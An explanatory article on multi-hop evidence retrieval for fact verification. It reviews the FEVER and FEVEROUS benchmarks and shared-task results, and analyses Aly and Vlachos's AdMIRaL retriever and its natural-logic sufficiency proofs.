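# Andreas Vlachos and Rami Aly on multi-hop evidence retrieval for fact verification

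## How much FEVER and FEVEROUS systems lost in finding evidence

A fact verification system retrieves evidence for a claim and then gives a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. Andreas Vlachos co-created two benchmarks for comparing such systems, each a collection of claims for which people have already recorded the right verdict and the evidence behind it. FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) appeared in 2018, when Vlachos worked at the University of Sheffield, with James Thorne as first author. FEVEROUS, which adds tables and lists to the evidence, came out of the University of Cambridge in 2021, with Rami Aly as first author and Vlachos and Thorne among the co-authors. Both benchmarks require systems to find the evidence in Wikipedia before judging a claim. Much of the early research suggested that systems lost more performance when retrieving evidence than when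 judging claims, and Aly and Vlachos built a retriever, AdMIRaL, in response in 2022.

Some claims can be verified only with evidence from more than one Wikipedia page. The example in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous US county. A sentence on the riots page places them in Los Angeles County, and a sentence on the county's page gives its rank by population. Neither sentence is enough alone, but together they form an evidence set, a group of sentences or table cells that suffice to verify a claim. The claim doesn't name Los Angeles County, so a person checking it would find the name on the riots page and then look up the county. Each round of retrieval is a hop, and a multi-hop search uses what earlier rounds found to choose the next document.

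The example is a little easier than it looks, because the claim and the county page both contain the phrase "most populous county in the USA". A search using the claim's words might therefore find both pages in one round. The same may be true of many multi-hop claims in FEVEROUS.

Older retrieval methods match words. TF-IDF gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a document and the rarer it is in the whole collection. BM25, a standard ranking formula, scores documents by the words they share with the query and, as Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, also corrects for document length. Newer methods use a neural network trained to turn texts into numerical vectors. A dense index stores one or more vectors for every document, and the search returns the documents whose vectors lie closest to the query's. This can find a paraphrase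 that shares no words with the claim, but it requires storing vectors for millions of documents.

Recall measures how much of the required evidence a search returns, and Recall@k counts only the first k items. Either can be scored by giving credit for each required page or sentence, or only for a complete evidence set. A system that finds the riots page but misses the county page gets half credit under the first method and none under the second.

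### Where the 2018 baseline lost its claims

FEVER holds 185,445 claims, which average 9.4 tokens (roughly words) in length. Annotators wrote the claims from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, then altered many by negating them, swapping one entity for another, or making them more general or more specific. Other annotators, who did not know the source sentence, chose the verdict and marked the evidence. For 12.15% of the claims, the evidence came from several pages.

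The baseline system of Thorne and colleagues uses a TF-IDF search to pick five pages, then a second TF-IDF ranking to pick five sentences from those pages. A classifier reads the sentences alongside the claim and outputs a verdict. On the development set, which researchers use for tuning, the five pages contained a complete evidence set for 55.30% of the claims that need evidence. After sentence selection the figure was 44.22%, so more than half of these claims reached the classifier without the evidence needed to settle them.

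The authors named selecting the evidence sentences as the most challenging part of the task, but more coverage was lost in page retrieval (44.70 points) than in sentence selection (another 11.08). The two steps are hard to separate because taking 100 pages instead of five would have raised page coverage to 86.59%, but the sentence ranker would then have had to find the same few sentences among many times more text. Skipping sentence selection also hurt the baseline, whose label accuracy fell from 52.09% to 41.57% when the authors gave the classifier whole pages.

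Multi-page claims are too few to explain most of the page-level loss. Even if the baseline had failed on all of them, most of the missing 44.70 points would have to come from claims that can be verified from a single page.

On the test set, the FEVER baseline chose the right verdict for 50.91% of claims, but the figure dropped to 31.87% when supported and refuted verdicts also had to come with correct evidence. In a manual check of 961 wrong answers, the system had retrieved no correct evidence in 58.27% of cases, and in 13.84% it had suitable evidence that the classifier misjudged. In 21.85%, the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed, so part of the measured loss comes from incomplete annotation. Missed evidence on roughly this scale is to be expected, since the ordinary annotators had found only 72.36% of the evidence that expert annotators found with no time limit.

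A fairer way to compare the two stages is to correct one at a time. With the baseline's retrieved sentences and a perfect classifier, the development score would have been 62.81%, against an actual 32.57%. With the baseline's classifier and the annotators' own sentences, label accuracy was 80.82%. Better evidence therefore offered a gain of about 48 points, compared with 30 for better classification. Still, 30 points is a large loss after retrieval, and the 13.84% figure in the error analysis makes the classifier seem less at fault than this comparison does.

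### What FEVEROUS changed

A quirk of FEVER's scoring weakened the pressure to retrieve well. A correct verdict of not enough information needed no evidence, so a system could score 33% on the balanced test set by giving that verdict every time. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, closed this gap by requiring evidence for all three verdicts. They also opened the search to whole Wikipedia articles, with 95.6 million sentences and 11.8 million tables. The 87,026 claims average 25.3 tokens. Each claim scores 1 or 0:

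$$
\text{Score}(y,\hat{y},\mathbb{E},\hat{E})=
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } \hat{y}=y \text{ and } E\subseteq\hat{E} \text{ for some } E\in\mathbb{E}\\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $y$ is the correct verdict, $\hat{y}$ is the system's verdict, $\mathbb{E}$ is the collection of evidence sets that the annotators recorded, and $\hat{E}$ is the evidence that the system returned. A system may return at most five sentences and 25 table cells. Irrelevant items within that limit do not lower the score, so that systems are not penalized for returning good evidence that the annotators overlooked.

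One claim in the dataset is that Martin Berkeley wrote the screenplay of *Red Sundown*, which was based on a story by Lewis B. Patten, who often published under three listed pen names. The evidence set consists of two cells from the film's infobox (screenplay and source story) and one sentence from Patten's page with the pen names. The correct verdict is "supported". A system scores 1 if it returns all three items and answers "supported", even if it also returns four irrelevant sentences. It scores 0 if it misses the pen-name sentence, even if its verdict is confident and correct, or if it returns all the evidence but answers "refuted".

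The 2021 FEVEROUS baseline matched names in the claim to page titles and used TF-IDF to choose the remaining pages. Its Recall@5 for pages was 69% on the development set. After selecting sentences, tables and cells, it had a complete evidence set for 29% of claims, and its final score on the test set was 0.18. When given the annotators' evidence instead, the verdict model reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.70. F1 combines precision and recall for one verdict, and the macro average weights the three verdicts equally. The average is lower than the model's F1 on the two most common verdicts, 0.89 for supported and 0.87 for refuted, because its F1 was only 0.34 for not enough information, a label that 3% of the training claims carry.

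Twelve teams then competed on unseen claims in a shared task, which Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe in *Fact Extraction and VERification Over Unstructured and Structured information (FEVEROUS) Shared Task*. The table gives the top five entries, the baseline and one lower-ranked entry. Its last column covers only the 1,195 test claims for which annotators had picked multi-hop reasoning as the main difficulty.

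| System | Evidence recall | Label accuracy | Score | Score on multi-hop claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bust a move! | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Papelo | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| NCU | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Z team | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| EURECOM_Fever | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Baseline | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Martin Funkquist | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

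The winner of the FEVEROUS competition got both the verdict and the evidence right for 27% of claims. Across all entries, this score had a correlation of 0.97 with evidence recall, compared with 0.53 in the 2018 FEVER competition. In *Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification*, the AdMIRaL paper, Aly and Vlachos (2022) give the correlation between retrieval and fact-checking accuracy as one of their reasons for working on retrieval.

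### Multi-hop claims, and what the label covers

The two teams with some form of multi-hop retrieval, Bust a move! and Papelo, did not pull ahead on multi-hop claims, as they should have if missing second documents were the main problem. Bust a move! reached the best score on these claims, 0.14, but NCU and Martin Funkquist matched it without any multi-hop search, and Papelo fell below the baseline. Funkquist's system chose its pages and sentences by plain TF-IDF and used neural models only for tables and their cells. Its near-zero F1 on refuted and not-enough-information claims means that it answered "supported" almost every time, so tying for first did not require a strong system.

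The organisers' explanation is that matching on the claim alone is enough for many of these claims. FEVEROUS counts a claim as multi-hop if its evidence comes from two or more sections or articles, so two sections of one article qualify, and the definition doesn't require the second source to be hard to find. The *Red Sundown* claim needs two articles, and it names the subjects of both. For about 84% of claims in the dataset, the evidence pages directly match a word or phrase in the claim. A separate category, which makes up 1.3% of the dataset, is closer to the Los Angeles County problem because it covers claims whose evidence needs search terms beyond the named entities. One of these claims is about a player named only as Evans, and the annotator had to search for his signing with the Cincinnati Bengals to find out that he was DeQuin Evans.

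Neither team gave multi-hop search a clean test, so their results do not show that it is unhelpful. The winning system, which Bouziane, Perrin and colleagues (2021) describe in *FaBULOUS*, fetched three pages with BM25 and then ran its multi-hop search only over passages from those pages, so later hops could not reach a page that BM25 had missed. Papelo's system, described in Malon (2021), *Team Papelo at FEVEROUS*, could fetch new pages. A language model reads the evidence so far and generates the title and text of a missing piece, and the system fetches that page and keeps whatever overlaps most with the generated text. Allowing up to seven hops raised the number of development claims with complete evidence from 2,661 to 2,745, out of 7,890, and the score from 0.271 to 0.281. The gain was small, but the system was also held back by its sentence ranker, which, because of a benchmarking mistake,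 recalled 38.75% of the relevant sentences, compared with 52.65% for the baseline's.

Most of the winning system's retrieval loss happened within pages it had already found. The three pages it retrieved with BM25 contained full evidence for about 82% of development claims, but only about 40% still had it after the system selected five sentences and 25 cells. A better way of finding the next document would not have reduced that loss. Bouziane and colleagues attributed BM25's strength to the many named entities in the claims, and found that retrieving five or more pages made passage selection significantly worse.

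However, the winning system's evidence recall fell to 0.20 on multi-hop claims, less than half its overall 0.43, while its label accuracy hardly changed (0.55, against 0.56 overall). Finding complete evidence was clearly harder for these claims. The shared-task results cannot show whether the difficulty was in finding a second page that the claim didn't name or just in having to collect more pieces of evidence at once.

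### What the correlation of 0.97 can and cannot show

Some of the correlation follows from the scoring rule. A system gets credit for a claim only if it returned a complete evidence set, so its overall score cannot exceed the share of claims for which it did so. A team with a recall of 0.03 was bound to finish near the bottom. Aly and colleagues attribute the jump from 0.53 to 0.97 to FEVER's scoring, which required no evidence for not-enough-information verdicts and so let a system earn a large part of its score without retrieving anything.

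Label accuracy correlated with the score almost as strongly, at 0.92, in both competitions. Teams that were good at retrieval tended to be good at verdicts too, so comparing finished systems cannot separate the effects of the two skills. The bottom four entries, with recalls between 0.03 and 0.12, also inflate the coefficient by widening the range. Among only the five teams that beat the baseline's 0.18, the correlation is about 0.43, though five teams are too few for a reliable estimate.

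Teams that did better at finding evidence did not always score higher. In the FEVEROUS competition, Bust a move! and Z team had the same recall, 0.43, but finished four points apart, with label accuracies of 0.56 and 0.49. *Neural Re-rankers for Evidence Retrieval in the FEVEROUS Task* (Saeed, Alfarano and colleagues, 2021) reports that EURECOM_Fever had the best evidence F1 in the competition, but the team came fifth. In the 2018 results, reported in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), the winner scored 64.21% with a recall of 70.91%, ahead of two teams with recalls above 80%. Another team had the highest recall, 86.07%, but scored 28.67% because it got only a third of the verdicts right.

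The experiments with annotators' evidence change the evidence while holding the verdict model fixed, so they support the diagnosis that retrieval causes the loss better than the correlation does. The stronger of the winner's two verdict models labelled 84% of development claims correctly from the annotators' evidence and 58% from its own retrieved evidence. But the annotators' evidence is complete and also contains few distractions, so missing evidence may not explain the whole gap. Malon's experiments give some idea of how much the distractions matter. A model trained on the annotators' evidence scored 84.8% on such evidence and 57.2% on retrieved evidence. The same kind of model trained on retrieved evidence, including irrelevant sentences, scored 66.1% on retrieved evidence, a gain of nearly nine points without retrieving any new sentences. Malon attributes the largest part of Papelo's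 improvement over the baseline to the verdict model rather than the extra hops.

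## How the 2022 retriever finds the next document

Before AdMIRaL, most systems that searched in several hops either compared an updated query with every document in the collection at each hop or followed hyperlinks from pages they had already found. Aly and Vlachos wanted to avoid both the large dense index that the first approach needs and the hand-set rules that came with the second.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval*, took the first approach with their system MDR. In the first hop, MDR searches a dense index with the claim as the query. In the second, it joins the claim and a passage it found into one text, encodes that text as a new query and searches the whole collection again. With the Rodney King claim, the new query would include the riots page, which names Los Angeles County. There are too many possible pairs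 of passages to score them all, so MDR keeps only the best few after each hop.

*Baleen* (Khattab, Potts and Zaharia, 2021) shortens the text it carries from one hop to the next. One of the paper's test claims is that the MVP of a game Red Flaherty umpired entered the Baseball Hall of Fame. Baleen finds Flaherty's page, keeps the sentence that lists the World Series he umpired, adds it to the claim and searches again. The second search leads to the 1965 World Series and its MVP, Sandy Koufax, and a third leads to Koufax's page. Baleen stores a vector for every token and scores each passage only on the parts of the query that match it best, so the words "Hall of Fame" need not lower the score of a passage about the 1965 World Series. But it still searches the full collection at every hop, as MDR does.

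Retrieve-and-rerank systems fetch candidate pages with little computation, rank their sentences with a stronger model and use the best sentences to find more pages. Stammbach's 2021 system, described in *Evidence Selection as a Token-Level Prediction Task*, fetches pages using TF-IDF and Wikipedia's search tool. A neural model then scores every token on a page and averages the scores within each sentence. To find more pages, the system follows hyperlinks, as Stammbach and Neumann (2019) had done in *Team DOMLIN*. Aly and Vlachos object that the 2021 system lowers the scores of linked pages by a fixed factor, on the assumption that evidence from the first hop matters more. A factor that suits one dataset may not suit another, and many document collections have no hyperlinks.

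### Generating titles with GENRE

AdMIRaL finds its next page by generating the title, an idea it takes from De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*. Their system, GENRE, uses BART, a language model that takes in one text and produces another, one token at a time. The score of a page is the probability that BART gives to its title:

$$
\text{score}(e\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)
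$$

Here $x$ is the input, such as a claim, $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the tokens in the title of page $e$, $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before the $i$th, and $\theta$ are the model's trained parameters. If BART gave "Seth" a probability of 0.5 and then "Meyers" 0.8, the page *Seth Meyers* would score 0.4. This is autoregressive retrieval, in which each token depends on the ones before it. It needs a list of titles but no stored vectors for the pages.

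GENRE does not process the text of the pages, so it depends on their having meaningful titles. When De Cao and colleagues trained it to generate numerical identifiers instead of titles, its accuracy at matching names in a text to Wikipedia pages fell from 88.8% to 68.5%. It is best at copying a name already in the input. In a test on 50 pages newer than its training data, it was right in all 19 cases where the text used the exact title and in 14 of the other 31.

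GENRE is weak at finding pages that the claim doesn't name. In tests by Aly and Vlachos, its Recall@5 for pages was 0.89 on FEVER as a whole but only 0.19 on claims that need two pages. A sentence from the first page often contains the missing name, and AdMIRaL puts such sentences into BART's input.

### The Emmy Awards claim, step by step

The main example in the AdMIRaL paper is a FEVER claim that an Iraqi comedian born in 1973 hosted the 66th Primetime Emmy Awards. The page on the ceremony lists Seth Meyers as the host, and his page describes him as an American comedian born in December 1973, so the two pages together refute the claim.

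The claim mentions the ceremony but not Meyers, and the word "Iraqi" makes his page harder to find. A search on the claim alone will tend to return pages about Iraqi comedians instead. BM25 is especially prone to this because it gives more weight to rarer words, and "Iraqi" is rarer than "born" or "hosted". If the claim had said "American", it would have been true and also closer to the wording of Meyers's page. A false detail in a claim may therefore misdirect the search for evidence to check it. AdMIRaL can get around this by using the ceremony page, which names the actual host.

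AdMIRaL starts by fetching candidate pages with GENRE and BM25, using only the claim. On FEVER it takes the top ten, and the token-level model from Stammbach picks the five best sentences from them. The paper's illustration shows three:

1. Jack McBrayer is an American actor and comedian, born in May 1973.
2. Tom Bergeron is an American television personality, born in 1955.
3. Seth Meyers hosted the ceremony for the first time.

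McBrayer is a tempting false lead, as a comedian born in the right year.

A second model, which constructs a natural-logic proof, determines whether the sentences are enough to settle the claim. These five are not enough because none gives Meyers's nationality or date of birth. BART therefore receives the claim and the five sentences, each preceded by its page title in square brackets. It generates the identifier of a sentence to build on, then the title of a new page. The correct output for this claim is sentence 3 followed by *Seth Meyers*, which gives AdMIRaL the ceremony's page and Meyers's page as a pair.

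The sentence ranker then picks a new top five from the best-scoring pairs, and the proof model checks again. If the claim needed a third page, the next BART model would generate two sentence identifiers before the title.

### How AdMIRaL scores a set of pages

A pair such as the ceremony's page and Meyers's gets a single score, which combines how relevant the first page's sentences are and how well they lead to the second page. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

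$$
\text{score}(D_{t+1}\mid c,E_t)=\sum_{S}\,p_\theta(S\mid c,E_t)\;p_\theta(d_{t+1}\mid c,E_t,S)
$$

The claim is $c$, and $E_t$ consists of the five sentences that the ranker chose after hop $t$. $S$ is a selection of one sentence from each page already in the set, $d_{t+1}$ is the new page, and $D_{t+1}$ is the set with the new page added. The first probability is that BART chooses the sentences in $S$, and the second is that it then generates the new page's title. Both are products over tokens, as in GENRE. If the same pages supply several suitable sentences, the formula adds the results for all of them.

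The numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that one of the other two sentences also comes from the ceremony's page and describes the programmes the awards honoured.

| Sentence chosen | Its probability | Next title | Probability of title | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyers hosted the ceremony | 0.50 | *Seth Meyers* | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The awards honoured US television | 0.10 | *Seth Meyers* | 0.20 | 0.02 |
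| McBrayer is a comedian born in 1973 | 0.35 | *Kenneth Parcell* | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The ceremony page and *Seth Meyers* score 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 as a pair. McBrayer's page and *Kenneth Parcell*, his character in the sitcom *30 Rock*, score 0.28. If AdMIRaL had used only the title probability, Parcell would have ranked above Meyers, 0.80 to 0.60. The McBrayer sentence leads more clearly to its next page, but it is less likely to be the right place to start.

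### Searching only real titles

AdMIRaL uses beam search because it can't score every possible pair. After each token, it keeps and extends only the 25 most probable partial outputs. Some of the 25 may build on the sentence about Meyers and others on the one about McBrayer. The final scores are approximate, because an output dropped early adds nothing to the sum. MDR also uses beam search, but at each step it compares a query with all the stored passages, whereas AdMIRaL only has to choose the next token from BART's vocabulary.

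On its own, BART could generate a plausible title for a page that doesn't exist. AdMIRaL prevents this with a prefix tree, which stores every real title as a path of tokens and stores shared beginnings only once. After "Seth", the tree allows tokens that continue a real title, such as "Meyers", and every other token gets a probability of zero. De Cao and colleagues' tree for about six million Wikipedia titles takes up around 600 MB.

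BART also has to generate sentence identifiers before a title. It can generate only identifiers outside square brackets and only titles inside them. GENRE already used this mechanism to copy a text and add the right Wikipedia title after each name.

The public code in the *AdMIRaL* repository on GitHub is a later reimplementation that keeps only the best set of pages after each hop. It also uses a different sentence ranker for FEVER, with slightly lower retrieval scores, so running it does not exactly replicate the published system.

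### Training on incomplete evidence

Aly and Vlachos trained a separate BART model for each hop. For the second hop, they took claims with two evidence sentences, left one sentence in the input and held out the other. They trained the model to generate the identifier of the input sentence and the title of the page containing the held-out one. For the Emmy claim, the input would contain the sentence about Meyers hosting, and the target output would be that sentence's number and the page title *Seth Meyers*.

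They also added irrelevant sentences from other candidate pages and shuffled the order. Otherwise the model might have learned to always build on the first sentence, which would fail whenever the ranker put someone like McBrayer at the top.

Datasets often don't record which piece of evidence should come first, though the order can matter a great deal. Xiong and colleagues tested MDR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two Wikipedia passages. When they ignored passage order in training, the share of questions for which the top two results were the right pair fell from 65.9% to 17.6%. Even a single-hop search did better, at 25.2%. Khattab and colleagues solved the problem for Baleen by using a partly trained retriever to identify which required passage was easiest to find next.

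Aly and Vlachos made a training example for each way of holding out one sentence. Some of these examples reverse the search order, giving the model Meyers's date of birth and training it to find the ceremony's page. This is probably harmless here because the claim names the ceremony, but such examples may teach the model little about finding pages that a claim doesn't name.

This training also requires people to label the right pages for each claim. Thorne's *Data-Efficient Auto-Regressive Document Retrieval for Fact Verification* describes a way to train title generators without such labels.

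### What joint scoring adds

Aly and Vlachos compared AdMIRaL with simpler versions on FEVER to test whether scoring sentences and titles together helped. They do not say whether a system that finds one of two required pages gets half credit for recall. Exact match is stricter, because the system must return the required pages and no others.

| Version | Recall@5, two-hop claims | Exact match, two-hop claims | Exact match, all claims |
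|---|---|---|---|
| First retrieval only | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Without joint scoring | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Scoring sets of pages directly | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Top sentence only | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| AdMIRaL | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| AdMIRaL with hyperlinks | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.89 |

Without joint scoring, the retriever generates new titles but places them after the best pages from the first hop. If McBrayer's page was at the top, it stays there. The ceremony and Meyers pages may both still make the top five, so recall doesn't drop, but the top two pages are not the right pair. Joint scoring therefore greatly improved the ranking (0.51 against 0.32) without finding more of the right pages. Having fewer irrelevant pages near the top could help a verdict model, given how much irrelevant evidence hurt the FEVEROUS systems, but Aly and Vlachos don't measure the effect on verdicts.

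Weighing several sentences seems to matter less than the formula implies. Using only the top-ranked sentence gave slightly better exact match than the full system (0.52 against 0.51), though recall was four points lower. Most of the gain in exact match probably comes from treating the old page and the new one as a pair that can move to the top together.

AdMIRaL was supposed to work without hyperlinks, but its two-hop recall rose from 0.71 to 0.85 when Aly and Vlachos appended each sentence's links to the input. BART was evidently missing many second pages that a link would have pointed to. As Aly and Vlachos acknowledge, the benchmarks' creators used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to construct them, which partly explains the gain. Titles and links might both be less useful on a collection of news articles.

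The later hops also depend heavily on the first. Starting from BM25 alone, AdMIRaL raised two-hop recall from 0.065 to 0.370. This gain of about 30 points is similar to the 35 points it gains from its usual start, but the final recall is roughly half the usual level.

### The DeSePtion test

Aly and Vlachos then took models trained on FEVER and tested them on 1,000 claims from *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020), which were designed to make FEVER systems fail. Some of the claims swap words for near-synonyms, use ambiguous names or restate dates ("4 years before 2005" for 2001). To make multi-hop claims, Hidey and colleagues took a FEVER claim and added a description of someone or something mentioned on its evidence page. For example, they extended a claim about the film *The Nice Guys* by describing its director as a Danish screenwriter known for *Lethal Weapon*. A system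 has to work out that the director is Shane Black and then check his page.

| Version | Recall@5, FEVER two-hop | Recall@5, DeSePtion two-hop | Exact match, FEVER two-hop | Exact match, DeSePtion two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First retrieval only | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Without joint scoring | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| AdMIRaL | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

On DeSePtion, AdMIRaL led by 0.74 to 0.72 in recall and 0.56 to 0.50 in exact match. Aly and Vlachos conclude that adding new pages at a fixed position is brittle. The results are consistent with this, but both the gaps and the dataset are small. Only 239 of the claims are multi-hop and have evidence to find (188 ordinary multi-hop claims and 51 that also involve comparing dates). If those are the claims in the two-hop columns, the recall gap is about five claims and the exact-match gap about 14. The paper reports no significance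 test for either. In the half of the set that the FEVER organisers used as a blind test, annotators judged only 81% of the claims to be well formed, with the right verdict and evidence.

The advantage in exact match was also only six points, compared with 19 on ordinary FEVER claims. If joint scoring made the system more robust, its advantage should hold up or grow on harder claims, but it isn't clear that evidence for these claims was harder to find. The first retrieval had a two-hop recall of 0.54 on DeSePtion, higher than its 0.36 on FEVER, which left less for the second hop to add.

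Hidey and colleagues built their claims to defeat whole systems, so a claim can be hard for the verdict model but easy for the retriever. One claim is that the MVP of the 1976 Canada Cup was born before the tournament was first held. Their own system found the pages for the tournament and for Bobby Orr, the MVP, but couldn't compare the two dates.

The comparison is also limited to a reduced version of AdMIRaL. Running Stammbach's hyperlink system on the same claims would have tested the argument against fixed weights more directly.

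## How a natural-logic proof decides whether the evidence is enough

After each hop, AdMIRaL checks whether its five best sentences are enough to support or refute the claim. Aly and Vlachos used natural logic for this rather than a classifier that takes in the claim and sentences together and outputs yes or no. A natural-logic proof works through the claim phrase by phrase, so it also shows which part still lacks evidence.

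### Four relations and one rule

Natural logic compares phrases of the claim directly with phrases of the evidence. Many other logical systems first translate sentences into formulas, and errors in the translation carry over into the result. *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) describes a version that identifies valid inferences from words and syntax. It treats the meaning of a phrase as a set. For example, the set of crows lies inside the set of birds, so evidence about a crow can support a claim about a bird.

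Natural logic defines seven relations between two phrases, and AdMIRaL uses four of them. In the definitions, $x$ and $y$ are the sets of things the two phrases refer to, and $U$ is the set of everything.

| Relation | Definition | Example | Meaning for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | $x = y$ | couch, sofa | The evidence confirms the phrase |
| Negation | $x \cap y = \emptyset$ and $x \cup y = U$ | human, nonhuman | The evidence contradicts the phrase |
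| Alternation | $x \cap y = \emptyset$ and $x \cup y \neq U$ | cat, dog | The evidence contradicts the phrase |
| Independence | All other cases | hungry, hippo | Evidence for the phrase is missing |

The evidence is sufficient unless a phrase of the claim has the label "independence". A contradiction counts as evidence found, because the search must find evidence for checking false claims as well as true ones.

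AdMIRaL also uses independence in place of the remaining relations, including entailment, where one set lies inside the other. Aly and Vlachos give the example of a claim that Ryan Gosling has been to Africa, with evidence that he has been to Tunisia. The evidence entails the claim because Tunisia is in Africa, but nothing retrieved so far states this. Labelling the pair as independent makes AdMIRaL look for a page that does.

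### The Emmy claim before and after the second page

Aly and Vlachos give two labels from the first proof for the Emmy claim: equivalence for the name of the awards and independence for "by an Iraqi comedian". The labels with an asterisk are illustrative.

| Claim phrase | Evidence after the first hop | Label | Evidence after the second hop | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 66th Primetime Emmy Awards | Title of the ceremony's page | Equivalence | Title of the ceremony's page | Equivalence* |
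| was hosted | Meyers hosted the ceremony | Equivalence* | Meyers hosted the ceremony | Equivalence* |
| by an Iraqi comedian | Nothing related | Independence | Meyers is an American comedian | Alternation* |
| born in 1973 | Nothing about the host | Independence* | Meyers was born on December 28, 1973 | Equivalence* |

AdMIRaL keeps searching after the first proof because that proof contains independence. The second proof doesn't, so AdMIRaL accepts the evidence, and a separate verdict model can use the conflict over nationality to refute the claim.

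The rule does not check that the matched phrases are about the same person. If the model matched the claim's last two phrases with Jack McBrayer, the other American comedian born in 1973, it would label them alternation and equivalence, and AdMIRaL would wrongly accept the evidence without finding Meyers's page. The model has to learn from its training proofs to avoid such matches.

### Training proofs adapted from ProoFVer

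No dataset had natural-logic proofs labelled for sufficiency, so Aly and Vlachos adapted the output of an earlier system that used proofs to reach verdicts. That system, *ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021), uses a trained BART model to go through a claim from left to right and generate, for each part, a matching evidence phrase and the relation between the two. Fixed rules then turn the sequence of relations into a verdict. In one example, the claim has "short story" where the evidence has "novel". A work can't be both, so the relation is alternation and the claim is refuted.

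For each training claim, Aly and Vlachos obtained one ProoFVer proof from complete evidence and one from incomplete evidence. They changed every entailment label to independence, then changed as few other labels as possible so that each proof correctly showed whether the evidence was sufficient. If the evidence was incomplete but the proof had no independence label, they gave one to the pair of phrases with the least similar vectors. If the evidence was complete but some phrases were still labelled independence, they looked for matches in databases of synonyms, antonyms and paraphrases. They changed any remaining independence labels to equivalence if the claim was true and to negation if it was false.

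This procedure guarantees the right overall answer but not the right labels. In the Emmy example, "born on December 28, 1973" is more specific than "born in 1973", so the relation is strictly an entailment. The first change would turn it into independence. Because the claim is false, the last change would then turn it into negation, unless the databases contained a match. BART would learn from a proof in which Meyers's birth date contradicts the claim, even though it is the only part of his description that is fully correct in the claim.

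Proofs from incomplete evidence can also contain errors. A single independence label anywhere makes such a proof correct overall, so the procedure keeps the label even if it is on the wrong phrase. Such errors were probably common. In an evaluation reported in *QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023), annotators judged only 63.4% of ProoFVer's labels correct. Even when the claim and evidence phrases were identical, ProoFVer chose the wrong relation about 16% of the time, usually independence. ProoFVer had learned from proofs that Krishna and colleagues built largely with automatic rules, and Aly and colleagues suspect that this taught it shortcuts to the right verdict.

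### What the proof adds to retrieval

Aly and Vlachos compared several ways of judging whether evidence is sufficient on FEVER. The precision column gives the share of "insufficient" judgements that were right, and the last column gives the share of insufficient cases that each method identified. Both columns cover only multi-hop claims.

| Method | Recall@5, two-hop claims | Recall@5, all claims | Precision on insufficiency | Recall on insufficiency |
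|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "sufficient" | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always "insufficient" | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Plain classifier | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| ProoFVer's own proofs | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Word databases only | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| AdMIRaL's proofs | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Perfect judge | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Compared with always calling the evidence insufficient, using the proof raises two-hop recall by about two points, and perfect judgement would raise it by about five. The proof's gain is slightly smaller before rounding, since AdMIRaL's recall is 0.705 in the paper's main results.

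The proofs were better at assessing sufficiency than the small gain in retrieval suggests. Always answering "insufficient" was right 59% of the time, so the evidence was sufficient in the other 41% of cases. The precision and recall figures imply that AdMIRaL's proofs identified about 43% of those sufficient cases and the classifier about 20%, with overall accuracies of about 72% and 60%. The relabelling also seems to have helped despite its noise, because ProoFVer's unchanged proofs had lower precision and missed more of the insufficient cases.

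Always answering "sufficient" gives a recall of 0.65, although the first retrieval alone reaches only 0.36. The recall is higher because the second hop's pages evidently still reach the top five in this test. The proof affects how AdMIRaL merges documents from different hops as well as when the search ends, so the comparison is largely about which pages to put first.

The proof doesn't make the search much faster either. Aly and Vlachos note that the proof generator takes at least as much computation as the title generator, so checking whether to skip a hop would use up most of the time saved by skipping it.

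### Whether people can follow the proofs

A proof might still be useful if it helps a person see why the search stopped. Aly and Vlachos tested this with six students and ten claims. For each claim, three students saw the proof, with the relations in plain English, and three saw only the evidence sentences. All six predicted whether AdMIRaL would classify the evidence as sufficient. They were right 70% of the time with the proof and 50% without it, the rate expected from guessing.

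The study produced 60 judgements, or 30 for each condition. If all of them were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be:

$$
0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{30}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.24
$$

The interval runs from a 4-point disadvantage for the proofs to a 44-point advantage. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because students who judged the same claim in the same condition mostly agreed (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). If kappa is a fair estimate of how correlated their answers were, each set of 30 judgements carries about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly −20 to +60 points.

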